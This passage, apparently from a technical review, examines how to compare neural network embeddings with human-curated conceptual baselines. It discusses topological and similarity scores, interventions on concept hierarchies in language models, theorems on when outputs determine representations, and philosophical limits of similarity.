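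Much of the earlier evidence from global measures therefore reflected model size, though correlations of 0.39 and 0.45 are still well above zero. The ratio of coordinates to items was at most 8 in that study but 12 in the painting test, so an uncalibrated CKA score for the painting test could be badly inflated.

Calibration is reliable only if the shuffling suits the data. Gröger and colleagues point out that if the items come in groups, analysts need to restrict the shuffles to preserve the dependence between items. Shuffling all 64 paintings would test for any agreement between two models, even if they agree only on who painted what. Shuffling within each artist's work would test whether the models also agree on finer similarities.

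A shape-only score can't be calibrated this way, because it is the same for every pairing of the items. Every shuffled score, and therefore the threshold, equals the observed score, so the p-value is always 1, even for an excellent match. Ashoff and Rodu's permutation test avoids this by shuffling whole landscapes between spaces, but it estimates how different two spaces would look if they had the same shape, not how well an unstructured space would match the baseline.

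A shape-only test could get that information by comparing the model's embeddings with artificial clouds of random points that match them in number of points, number of dimensions and covariances but have no clusters. If these clouds score about as close to the three-clump drawing as the model does, the model's match is not evidence of concept structure. The comparison would also help with the problem of dimension, since distances between points would tend towards equality to roughly the same degree in the artificial clouds as in the embeddings.

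### The choice of distance and divisor

Every score so far also depends on how the analyst measures and rescales distances. Once embeddings have length 1, straight-line distance and cosine similarity are related by

(distance)² = 2 × (1 − cosine similarity)

The two measures put all pairs in the same order, so they give the same groups and the same minimum spanning tree, apart from ties, but the death values differ. Pairs with cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.5 have straight-line distances of 0.2 and 1, a ratio of 5. With 1 minus the cosine as the distance, the ratio is 25. Comparisons that use only links or ranks are unaffected, but landscapes, silhouettes and T all change.

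Rescaling can even reverse a ranking. Consider a nearly equidistant model in which cat–dog and car–truck are 0.9 apart and every other pair is 1 apart. The table compares it and the first model with the small ontology, using the Wasserstein distance between H0 diagrams, so lower is better:

| Divide each space by its | First model | Nearly equidistant model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest distance | 1.00 | 0.80 |
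| 90th percentile of distances | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Median distance | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Largest H0 death | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The first model separates animals from vehicles far more clearly, but it scores worse under the first two rules. Its items lie along a line, so its largest distance is much larger than the gap between the groups, and dividing by it makes all the deaths small. A single outlier in a real data set can have the same effect. Dividing by the largest death avoids this here, but it can make very different spaces identical in H0, as with the ring and the equidistant baseline.

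No divisor is right for every purpose, so analysts should choose one before seeing the scores and then check whether the ranking holds under other reasonable choices. For their item-matched measures, You and colleagues ran this kind of check. In one version, they replaced straight-line distances with distances that account for how the points spread out locally, and models still agreed far more on the links than on their lengths.

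## Whether matching geometry means matching behaviour

All the scores so far measure the positions of a model's embeddings. Later layers compute answers from those positions, and they may discard some differences between embeddings and magnify others. A model's embeddings could therefore closely match a curated baseline without the match affecting its answers.

On one view, a concept structure counts only if the model uses it. To test this, a researcher changes the part of a representation that seems to encode a concept and checks whether the model's answers change accordingly. Sakata and colleagues ran such interventions and warn that being able to read a concept from a model's activations doesn't show that the model relies on it.

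Ashoff and Rodu disagree and argue that geometry is informative by itself when test scores are saturated. Two of their models correctly named the artist of every painting but arranged the paintings differently, so only the embeddings distinguished the models. That difference would matter to a developer if it affected how the models handle new inputs.

### Reading a hierarchy and changing it

Sakata and colleagues derived concept vectors for parents such as "part of Asia", which can be used to test both whether a hierarchy is readable from a model's representations and whether it affects the model's answers. They estimated the linear maps behind these vectors by measuring how small changes to a child's representation in one layer alter its parent's in a later layer, and averaging over eight examples. Each domain and level of the hierarchy had its own map, 12 in all, which they tested on branches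 not used for fitting. For places, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They kept only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice question, so missing knowledge should not explain the failures.

The reading test picks the parent c whose vector v_c has the largest dot product with the child's representation. The intervention replaces one parent with another at every layer:

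h ← h + β‖h‖ (v_new − v_old)

Here h is the child's representation and β sets the strength of the change. For example, the researchers subtract "part of France" from Paris and add "part of Germany". The intervention succeeds if the model then finds Germany more probable than France. Each cell below gives reading accuracy, then intervention success:

| Model | Places | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
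|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

The controls rule out some simple explanations. Shuffling the parent labels within a level reduced accuracy from at least 0.74 to below 0.02, so the maps did more than distinguish general concepts from specific ones. Random changes of the same size almost never succeeded, with rates of 0.0014 for Llama 3.1 8B and at most 0.014 for any model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the maps also did better on both tests than two simpler methods:

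| Method | Accuracy | Intervention success |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's representations | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Linear classifier (support vector machine) | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Child-to-parent maps | 0.75 | 0.56 |

A small nonlinear network reached an accuracy of only 0.34. However, the interventions had side effects, and in Llama 3.1 8B they turned 21 percent of previously correct answers about unrelated parents into incorrect ones.

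Accuracy and intervention success differ most for Qwen3 14B on organisms, at 0.80 and 0.12. Using one map for all domains and levels in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy from 0.75 to 0.66 and intervention success more, from 0.56 to 0.36. Training two Llama models to follow instructions also reduced intervention success more than accuracy. Most failed interventions had no visible effect. In a follow-up experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, the model's top answer stayed the same in 86 percent of the failures.

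Qwen3 14B may still use the hierarchy despite the figure of 0.12. In the follow-up experiment, interventions on the same model succeeded for 82 percent of organisms when the new parent had the same grandparent as the old one, as when an animal moves from one order of mammals to another. When the grandparent had to change too, only 2 percent succeeded, although the model switched to the correct new grandparent 80 percent of the time. If the main test chose new parents freely, most of its changes would have required a new grandparent. Success also depended on the wording of the question, rising from 0.41 to 0.63 for Qwen3 8B on organisms when simple "is a" sentences replaced the multiple-choice format.

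Success also depends on where the researchers intervene. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing only layers 1 to 10 succeeded 40 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for layers 12 to 21. The model may already have passed the information on by layer 12. A failed intervention may therefore only mean that the researchers intervened in the wrong place or way, while a successful one is good evidence that a direction can affect the answers.

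Changing one link sometimes altered the rest of the chain correctly. When the researchers changed the city of Tiberias's country link from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. In tests where all three levels should have changed, the country changed in 30 percent of cases, the region in 56 percent and the continent in 63 percent. The higher levels changed more often than the country did, so the model probably doesn't derive each level from the one below it.

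### Different distances, same outputs

Distances can also change without any effect on behaviour. Suppose a network represents each item by two hidden numbers, which the next layer passes on unchanged as outputs. The first number separates vehicles from animals, and the second is 1 for the larger item of each pair. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers and Q is any invertible matrix, then

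W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x

The first layer can therefore transform the hidden numbers by Q, and the next layer can undo it. The table shows two such transformations. One divides the first number by 8, and the other, a shear, adds four times the second number to the first.

| | Original | Rescaled | Sheared |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (4, 1) |
| car | (4, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (4, 0) |
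| truck | (4, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (8, 1) |
| H0 deaths | 1, 1, 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1, 4, 4 |
| Closest pairs | cat–dog, car–truck | cat–car, dog–truck | dog–car |
| RSA correlation with the small ontology | 0.87 | 0 | −0.43 |

All three networks give the same outputs for every input, but only the original groups the animals together. A test based on distances would rank them very differently.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom of this kind there is in two-layer linear networks, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. They derived equations for every set of weights that performs a task as well as possible. Besides being transformed by Q, the hidden layer can include information that is irrelevant to the task, as long as the next layer ignores it or cancels it out. They took a network that had learned the positions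 of items in a hierarchy and arranged its hidden representations in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs, so the similarities between the items' representations no longer reflected the hierarchy.

The freedom largely disappears if the network must also keep its numbers small. One such condition minimises

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

which is the sum of the squared hidden values for all the inputs X and the squared weights of the second layer. Braun and colleagues prove that this fixes the similarities between items completely and makes them reflect the hierarchy. Minimising the squared weights of both layers also fixes the similarities, but they then reflect a mixture of the hierarchy and the inputs. So even two networks that compute the same function and keep their numbers small can differ in an RSA test.

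These numbers might stay small because small values protect a network from random errors in its weights. An error in the first layer matters more if the second layer has large weights, and an error in the second layer matters more if the hidden values are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected damage is proportional to the sum above. In the example, the sum is 36 for the original network, 67.5 for the rescaled one and 116 for the sheared one. Apart from rotations and reflections, only one arrangement reaches the minimum of 13.8. It keeps the animals together, and its H0 deaths are about 0.90, 0.90 and 1.73.

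Braun and colleagues found that the representations in a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits could also change without changing its predictions. They rearranged its representations of 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the digit it predicted for any image in the training set. They also added redundant neurons and rescaled existing ones while keeping the outputs exactly the same. Most of these altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when the researchers added noise to the weights.

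### When similar outputs imply similar embeddings

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether outputs can determine embeddings. They studied the last layer of models that choose among labels or next words, a family that includes most language models. These models give each input x an embedding f(x) and each label y a vector g(y), and compute

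p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all labels y′. An established theorem says that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear transformation. The theorem assumes that the embeddings and the label vectors each extend in every direction of the space. It still allows the rescaling and the shear above, so models with identical outputs can have different distances.

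Real models seldom have identical outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical ones guarantee much less. The usual measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, p′) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p′(y))

The divergence gives very little weight to improbable labels. If one model gives a photograph of a cat a one-in-a-million chance of being a spaceship and another gives it one in a billion, the difference adds about 0.000007 to the divergence. But the log-probabilities differ by 6.9, which can require a large change in the embeddings.

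The proof rearranges the labels around the space and moves each cluster of embeddings along with its label. As the label vectors get longer, both models become more certain of the same answers, although their embeddings stay as different as before. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence between the models' predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of embeddings are linear transformations of each other, never rose above 0.001.

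Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers trained from different random starts. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one classifier, and between cars and horses in the other. The classifiers had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. Their outputs also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the pair shows that models with equal performance can have different internal representations, but not that models with nearly equal outputs can. The embeddings also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room to place every class next to the ones it resembles.

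They also defined a stricter distance between outputs that does limit how different the embeddings can be. The limit is informative only when the distance is below 1/(2M), where M is the number of embedding dimensions. For 768 dimensions, that is about 0.0007. The two classifiers needed a distance below 0.25, but theirs was about 1.55. On artificial data, wider networks had more similar outputs by this measure and more similar embeddings.

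A more practical measure comes from Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. It compares logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, and so counts improbable labels fully. The follow-up proves that models with sufficiently close logits have embeddings that are close to linear transformations of each other. A small KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no label's probability falls below some minimum τ:

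(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

With τ = 0.001, a KL divergence of 0.001 still allows a squared logit distance of 191. Language models choose among tens of thousands of words, so τ would have to be smaller, which would make the bound even looser.

The choice of measure had a large effect when the researchers trained small "student" models to imitate larger "teacher" models. A linear classifier could read visual attributes from a student that matched its teacher's logits, but could hardly read them from one that matched the teacher's probabilities by KL divergence. A developer who checks only that a compressed model gives similar answers could miss this loss.

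### When similar representations imply similar function

Conversely, similar representations guarantee similar behaviour under certain conditions, as Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. They call two representations functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information the other has about the correct answers, and representationally similar if each contains all the information the other has about the input. The correct answer is a function of the input, so representational similarity implies functional similarity. The reverse does not hold because two networks can keep the same information about the answer while discarding different details of the input.

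In practice, a program can use only the information it is able to extract, so Almudévar and Ortega define both kinds of similarity relative to a chosen set of transformations, such as linear maps. The proof then requires that combining two allowed transformations gives another allowed one, and that a network always gives the same representation for the same input. They measure representational similarity by

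S = 1 − (smallest mean squared error in predicting Z₂ from Z₁) / (variance of Z₂)

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the two representations. They compute S in both directions and keep the lower value. This is an item-matched measure, so a match in shape doesn't satisfy it. The one-dimensional models that differ by swapping dog and car have identical H0 deaths, but S is only 0.20 for linear maps.

The study measured functional similarity by stitching, which connects the first part of one network to the last part of another with a small trained layer. Across 12,459 comparisons among layers of 58 image classifiers, it counted two layers as functionally similar if stitching in each direction kept more than 95 percent of the original accuracy. Nearly all pairs with a geometric similarity score S close to 1 met this standard. Many pairs with low S also met it, so low S is weak evidence that two layers differ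 in function. The experiments covered only supervised image classifiers without attention layers, and compared only networks of the same general type.

Agreement also depended on how fine-grained the task was. With the same embeddings, functional similarity was almost always at least as high for 20 broad classes as for the 100 narrower classes within them. Two models may therefore be interchangeable for telling animals from vehicles but not for telling cats from dogs.

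### Symmetries in the inputs

Some differences in geometry have no effect because of a symmetry in the inputs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give an example with four neurons that represent a direction on a circle. Each neuron has a preferred direction, 90 degrees from the next, and its response is

max(0, cos(direction shown − preferred direction))

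The four preferred directions can rotate together by any angle φ, and a linear readout can still recover the direction exactly. But the distances change. For four test directions, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees:

| | φ = 0 | φ = 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between neighbouring directions | 1.41 | 1 |
| Distance between opposite directions | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| H0 deaths | 1.41, 1.41, 1.41 | 1, 1, 1 |
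| H1 | No loop | One loop, from 1 to 1.41 |

At φ = 0, the four items look exactly like the equidistant baseline, even though the neurons represent the circle perfectly. Testing many more directions would reveal the loop at either angle.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth proved that such a rotation never affects performance if the inputs, the task and the measure of error all respect the symmetry. They then trained 1,000 networks to reconstruct rotated versions of a single handwritten character. The similarity between two nearby orientations correlated strongly with φ (0.76), but the reconstruction error did not (0.03). CKA scores between networks fell as the difference in φ grew (correlation −0.91).

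The problem does not arise in networks designed so that rotating the input rotates the representation. It also shrinks as the number of neurons grows. If each neuron responds to half the circle, the similarity between two directions can vary by 0.5 with four neurons but only 0.004 with 40. But training can bring the problem back by silencing most neurons or giving many of them the same preferred direction. The result doesn't apply if the task treats some orientations differently, for example because most photographs are upright. Collections of cats and trucks have no obvious symmetry like this, so the confound mainly affects concepts such as orientation or hue.

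### Reconciling the results

Braun and colleagues found that networks with the same outputs can have almost any arrangement of hidden representations. Nielsen and colleagues start from a theorem under which equal outputs fix the embeddings up to a linear transformation. These results are compatible because the theorem requires the label vectors to span the embedding space, so any change to an embedding affects some output. Braun and colleagues allow hidden directions that have no effect on the output, so the representations can even be arranged in the shape of an elephant.

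Almudévar and Ortega's guarantee is also compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that networks with the same representations can compute different functions, because the guarantee allows for a new final layer. Suppose two networks have identical embeddings, but the final layer of one swaps the labels "animal" and "vehicle". The networks disagree about every item, but Almudévar and Ortega would still count the embeddings as functionally similar, because a researcher could get the same answers from both by training a new final layer.

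None of these theorems is enough to justify a distance-based test, because the representations of two models with equal outputs can still differ by the rescaling or the shear. A measure that ignores every invertible linear transformation avoids this problem, but it is too lenient when there are more coordinates than items, as there are for the paintings.

The case for reading geometry by itself is therefore weaker than Ashoff and Rodu suggest. It still has some support, because small starting weights and penalties on large weights favour solutions whose geometry reflects the task. But Braun and colleagues also prove that, in linear networks, doing well on new data doesn't require a task-specific arrangement. This weakens the reason to expect that, among models with perfect test scores, the one with the more sensible arrangement will make fewer mistakes later. Developers could check this in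 real networks by testing whether topological scores predict errors on a new collection of data across many models with equal test scores.

### A summary built from what probes can read

One way to avoid the problem of rescaling is to apply topology to concepts instead of items. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, start by scoring how well a probe can read each concept from the embeddings:

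m_i = (error of the best constant guess) − (error of the best probe)

A score of 0 means that the embeddings don't help the probe at all. Next, they erase concept i, using an existing method that removes the information a linear probe could read, and measure the harm to concept j:

r(i → j) = 1 − (score of j after erasing i) / m_j

They combine the two directions, for example by averaging them, to get ρ_ij. The strength of the link is then

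s_ij = min(m_i, m_j) · ρ_ij

so a link is never stronger than the weaker of its two concepts.

Suppose the scores are 0.9 for "animal", 0.6 for "pet" and 0.5 for "red". Erasing "animal" reduces the score of "pet" to 0.12, a loss of 80 percent, and erasing "pet" reduces the score of "animal" to 0.54, a loss of 40 percent. The average loss is 0.6, so the link between them has strength 0.36. Suppose also that the links from "red" to "animal" and "pet" have strengths 0.05 and 0.04.

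The filtration runs from high values to low ones. Each concept appears at its score, and two groups merge when the threshold falls to the strongest link between them. The concept with the lower score then dies:

| Concept | Appears at | Merges at | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| red | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

"Animal" appears first and survives every merge. The difference measures how independent a concept is, so "red" is more independent than "pet" even though the probe detects it less well. The merging is again single-linkage clustering, using link strength instead of closeness.

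Pont and Garth prove that small changes to the embeddings produce proportionally small changes in the diagram, provided that the embeddings vary in every direction and a probe can read every concept. They also prove that the diagram stays the same under any invertible linear transformation in one version of the method, which uses squared error and a related measure of overlap between concepts. The rescaling and shear above would not change that version's diagram, because a linear probe can undo them.

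They also use the diagram to change a model. A person specifies a target diagram, such as one in which an unwanted concept no longer overlaps with the task, and an algorithm adjusts the embeddings to match. The target acts as a curated baseline for how concepts should interact. Pont and Garth tried this before applying seven existing methods for erasing concepts. In the Waterbirds images, for instance, a bird's habitat type tends to match its background, so a classifier can rely on the background. The table gives accuracy on the group each classifier handled worst, using the best erasure method in each column:

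| Data set | No erasure | Erasure alone | Concepts separated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56.5% | 27.9% | 74.7% |
| Bias in Bios | 78.8% | 59.5% | 83.5% |
| Dial Mention | 39.2% | 52.3% | 58.2% |
| Jigsaw | 53.3% | 55.6% | 61.1% |

Separating the concepts first helped every method on every data set, by 21.9 percentage points on average. Most of that gain came from Waterbirds and Bias in Bios, and the average gain on the other two data sets was about 6 points. These comparisons cover only cases in which a linear probe could recover little of the unwanted concept, and a nonlinear probe might still recover it.

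In another experiment, Pont and Garth trained small image classifiers (the students) to reproduce the diagram of a larger model (the teacher). For one type of student, a probe could recover 60.1 percent of the variation in the teacher's concepts, compared with 54.5 percent for the best existing method. This closer match did little for accuracy, which rose only from 73.4 to 73.7 percent, within the variation between runs. For the other type of student, an existing method did better on both measures.

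The diagram comes closer than distances do to measuring the model's use of a concept, but it still measures what an outside probe can read. The organism hierarchy in Qwen3 14B could therefore get high scores even though most interventions on it failed. If each score were based on how much the model's answers change when a researcher erases the concept, the diagram would summarise use, but it would also depend on the choice of method, as intervention results do.

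## Why no baseline is an absolute ground truth

Every comparison with a curated baseline measures agreement with something people have chosen or judged, such as a drawing, a set of ratings or an ontology. Ashoff and Rodu describe their tests as comparative and say they do not test alignment against "some absolute truth". A better baseline would not fully remove this dependence, because even the most favourable case leaves room for choice.

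Ashoff and Rodu made the morphing-shape images, so they know exactly how each one arose. The images form a ring based on how they were constructed, but their labels divide them into six groups. Which network matches best depends on whether a developer uses the ring or the six groups as the baseline, and Ashoff and Rodu treat that choice as a matter of preference.

The ring depends on how Ashoff and Rodu built the dataset. Five of the morphs follow a natural order from the point to the circle, which they treat as having infinitely many sides. They added a sixth morph, from the circle back to the point, to close the ring, because the six shapes would otherwise form a line.

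### Different purposes, different ontologies

Schwalbe and colleagues, following a 1998 paper by Nicola Guarino, write that an ontology "reflects a perspective on a domain". Botanists class the tomato as a fruit, but in 1893 the US Supreme Court classed it as a vegetable for tax purposes, reasoning that the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words. Neither classification is wrong, but a model can't match both.

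The same thing can happen with cat, dog, car and truck. The second model looked plainly wrong earlier because it pairs cat with car and dog with truck. But a farmer might group the cat with the car, which stay near the house, and the dog with the truck, which go out to work. If items in the same group are 2 apart and all other pairs are 4 apart, the RSA correlations are:

| Baseline | First model | Second model |
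|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 0.83 | −0.41 |
| House and farm work | −0.41 | 0.83 |

### How much people differ

Asking people directly doesn't produce a single answer either. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,799 people in the US about either ten animals or ten politicians. Each person had one target, such as a finch, and answered 36 questions like "Is a finch more similar to a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice, and people repeated their first answer 88 percent of the time.

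To count the variants of each concept, Marti and colleagues used a statistical model that sorts people into groups. It prefers few groups, but also wants people in the same group to give similar answers. The model expects two members of a group to agree about as often as one person agrees with their own earlier answer. A parameter α sets this rate:

expected agreement = (1 + α) / (1 + 2α)

With α = 0.16, the rate is 0.88. Disagreement beyond ordinary inconsistency therefore counts as evidence of a different concept.

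In the first experiment, each animal concept had 5 to 13 variants and each politician had 9 to 19. The chance that two randomly chosen people shared a variant was 14 to 70 percent for animals and 13 to 33 percent for politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged features instead, and the numbers of variants were similar. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

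A sample probably misses some variants, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Its basic form adds about

f₁² / (2f₂)

to the observed number, where f₁ is the number of variants found in just one person and f₂ the number found in exactly two. If a sample contains ten variants, with f₁ = 4 and f₂ = 2, the estimate is about 14. With a refined version, their estimates for the whole population ranged from about 5 to 50 variants per concept.

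Another of their figures is hard to interpret. They report that agreement between people averaged 50 percent, ranging from 33 to 62 percent across concepts, and conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But each question had only two possible answers, so even an evenly divided group would agree about 50 percent of the time, and the 33 percent figure can't be a simple rate of agreement.

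People also underestimated the disagreement, typically expecting about two-thirds of others to share their answer even when almost nobody did. A developer who draws a baseline alone may therefore overestimate how many people would draw the same one. The risk is probably greatest for borderline items. Marti and colleagues cite the linguist William Labov's work on cups and bowls, in which people disagreed more about unusual examples than typical ones.

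More recent evidence separates the stability of an average from agreement between individuals. Izydorczyk and Bröder (2026), in *Food, mammals, & countries*, collected similarity ratings for 80 items in each of these three domains:

| | Mammals | Food | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average ratings | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Average correlation between one person and the others | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
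| People excluded for a correlation below 0.25 | 7 | 35 | 98 |

The average ratings are very stable, so a new sample of similar people would give nearly the same table. Individuals still differ from the average, especially about countries. Some of this variation is noise, because each person rated only 5 percent of the pairs. But Izydorczyk and Bröder also removed the people who differed most, which makes agreement look higher.

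An average can even describe a structure that nobody has in mind. Suppose half of the people sort the four items into animals and vehicles, and the other half sort them as the farmer does. Averaging their tables puts cat–dog, dog–truck, truck–car and car–cat at 3, and the other two pairs at 4. The H0 deaths change from 2, 2 and 4 to 3, 3 and 3, so the two clusters in each original table disappear. The average also has a loop that forms at 3 and fills in at 4, which neither original table has.

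Some of the variation is related to expertise. In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) found that Italian chemists and laypeople organised examples of water differently in similarity ratings. Chemical composition also mattered more to the chemists when they judged what counts as water. A baseline should probably come from people who match the model's intended use, such as chemists for a chemistry model or shoppers for a shopping assistant.

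People agree more on some tasks than on others. In *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate*, 253 speakers of eight languages rated 207 basic concepts on 13 dimensions. About 66 percent of the variance was common to all participants, and only 4 percent was specific to a language. Agreement may have been higher partly because the researchers chose the dimensions in advance, whereas a general question about similarity leaves people to decide which respects matter.

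Two human baselines can also differ because they were measured differently, even if the people behind them think alike. In *Measuring individual semantic networks*, Aeschbach, Mata and Wulff (2025) simulated how well researchers can recover a person's network of concepts from word associations or from ratings of relatedness. Estimates of the network's absolute properties were so biased that comparisons between the two methods often meant little.

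### What a flat drawing cannot show

A drawing limits which structures people can express. On a flat page, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another. If two points are a distance r apart, any further point must lie on both circles of radius r centered on them. These circles cross at only two places, about 1.73r apart, so only one more point fits. In general, n equidistant points need at least n − 1 dimensions.

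Three equally distinct painters therefore fit on a page, but six equally distinct shapes need five dimensions. Ashoff and Rodu's equidistant baseline avoids the problem because they coded it instead of drawing it. Their drawing of six clusters does not. If the clusters are evenly spaced around a circle, the centres form a hexagon, which differs from six equidistant points as follows, after dividing by the largest distance:

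| | Hexagon | Six equidistant points |
|---|---|---|
| Distances | 0.5, 0.87 and 1 | All 1 |
| H0 deaths | Five at 0.5 | Five at 1 |
| Loops | One, from 0.5 to 0.87 | None |
| Voids | One, from 0.87 to 1 | None |

A developer who draws six clumps in a hexagon to mean "six distinct classes" has also specified, perhaps without noticing, that some classes are twice as far apart as others. A model that keeps all six equally far apart would get a worse H0 score than one that copies the hexagon. Dividing by the largest death would hide the difference in H0, but not the loop and void that only the hexagon has.

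A table of distances avoids this limit, since the tests use only distances. But six concepts require 15 numbers, and 80 require 3,160. Representing human judgements also seems to take far more than two dimensions. Izydorczyk and Bröder tried spaces of 1 to 20 dimensions, leaving out one pair at a time and using the other pairs to predict its distance. Predictions were best with 10 dimensions for mammals and countries and 14 for food.

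### Why similarity alone cannot choose the baseline

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that there is no neutral measure of overall similarity. Such a measure would settle which baseline is right. In his best-known example, which bags in a row at an airport are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. A spectator might compare their shapes and colours, the pilot their weights, and a passenger their owners and destinations.

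Counting shared properties doesn't help. Suppose that every set of things defines a property, namely membership of that set. Among n things, any two belong together to

2^(n−2)

sets, because each of the other n − 2 things can be either in or out. With four items, cat and dog share four sets: the two of them alone, the two with car, the two with truck, and all four items. Cat and truck also share four. By this count, a cat is as similar to a truck as to a dog.

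The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a similar result for predicates, the descriptions that are true of a thing. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as alike as two swans. *Epistemological Relativity* (Watanabe, 1986) presents a general theorem that also covers "grue", a colour word that Goodman invented to show that the same evidence can support conflicting predictions.

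In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, the philosopher Ben Blumson accepts that any two different things share the same number of properties, but denies that all things are therefore equally similar. One way to avoid that conclusion is to recognise fewer properties, for example by excluding negative ones such as "not red". Blumson argues that many versions of this approach fail, and proposes weighting each property by how natural or important it is.

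Suppose "animal" and "vehicle" each have a weight of 1, and every other set has a weight of 0.1. Cat and dog then share properties with a total weight of 1.3, while cat and truck share only 0.4. The farmer would give the larger weights to "stays near the house" and "goes out to work", so cat and car would score 1.3, and cat and dog would score 0.4.

The weights therefore do the same job as a curated baseline. Goodman objected that importance varies too much with context to support fixed distinctions. That is a serious problem for a general theory of similarity, but a test needs only weights that suit one purpose and stay fixed while the models are compared.

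Goodman also allowed an exception for simple qualities such as hue. He thought that if many laboratory methods produce closely matching maps, closeness on those maps can serve as a standard measure of similarity. He added that the experiments "create rather than reflect" this measure, and that it doesn't extend to whole objects, because the weight given to each quality still varies. On this view, a large table of odd-one-out choices is a reasonable standard for that task, but it doesn't measure how similar the objects really are.

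### Structure needs a specified relation

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing else about it. The mathematician Max Newman objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that knowing only that some relation has a given structure tells us almost nothing about that world.

Newman's illustration is a map with a dot for each person and a line between people who know each other. If each of four people knows exactly two of the others, the map is a ring. This is informative because we know what the lines mean. If we know only that some relation arranges the four people in a ring, we have learned only how many people there are, because we could always name four pairs that form a ring, whether or not the people in them had ever met.

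Newman shows that limiting the claim to "real" relations doesn't solve the problem, because relations with any desired structure are easy to find once the things have names. Limiting it to "important" relations requires a way to judge importance, and structure alone doesn't provide one. He concludes that we must know directly which relation the structure describes.

Shape-only tests partly meet this requirement, because the analyst specifies the relation, usually straight-line distance between embeddings. Many sets of 64 embeddings don't form three clumps by that measure, so finding three clumps is informative. But the clumps could correspond to painters, colours or something else, so the items' names matter too.

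Newman's objection fully applies if the analyst can choose the distance after seeing the data. If 64 embeddings with 768 coordinates are linearly independent, a linear transformation can move them to any 64 positions. The transformed embeddings can then match any baseline perfectly, including one that assigns every painting to the wrong artist. An analyst who learns a transformation from human judgements therefore needs to test it on new items.

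### Natural concepts and a shared target

Some accounts of concepts leave less room for arbitrary choices. As Blumson notes, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors agrees that counting shared properties cannot define similarity. Gärdenfors instead starts with distances along a few dimensions, such as those of colour. In his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), a natural property is a convex region, meaning anything between two members is also a member. For example, if two shades are red, so is every shade between them.

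Convexity rules out many strange groupings, but only after someone has chosen the space. Suppose one model has cat at 0, dog at 1 and car at 5. Any natural group that contains cat and car must then also contain dog, which lies between them. If a second model has cat at 0, car at 1 and dog at 5, cat and car can form a natural group without dog, but cat and dog can't form one without car. Perception experiments give good reasons to prefer one space for colour, but the right dimensions for artistic style are much less clear.

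Another candidate baseline is the structure that models seem to approach. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. In You and colleagues' summary, it holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input. If that is right, the shared representation might serve as a baseline that no human had to define.

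The evidence so far would support only part of such a baseline. Models agree more reliably on which concepts are neighbours than on the distances between them, so a shared baseline would specify neighbours better than a full set of distances.

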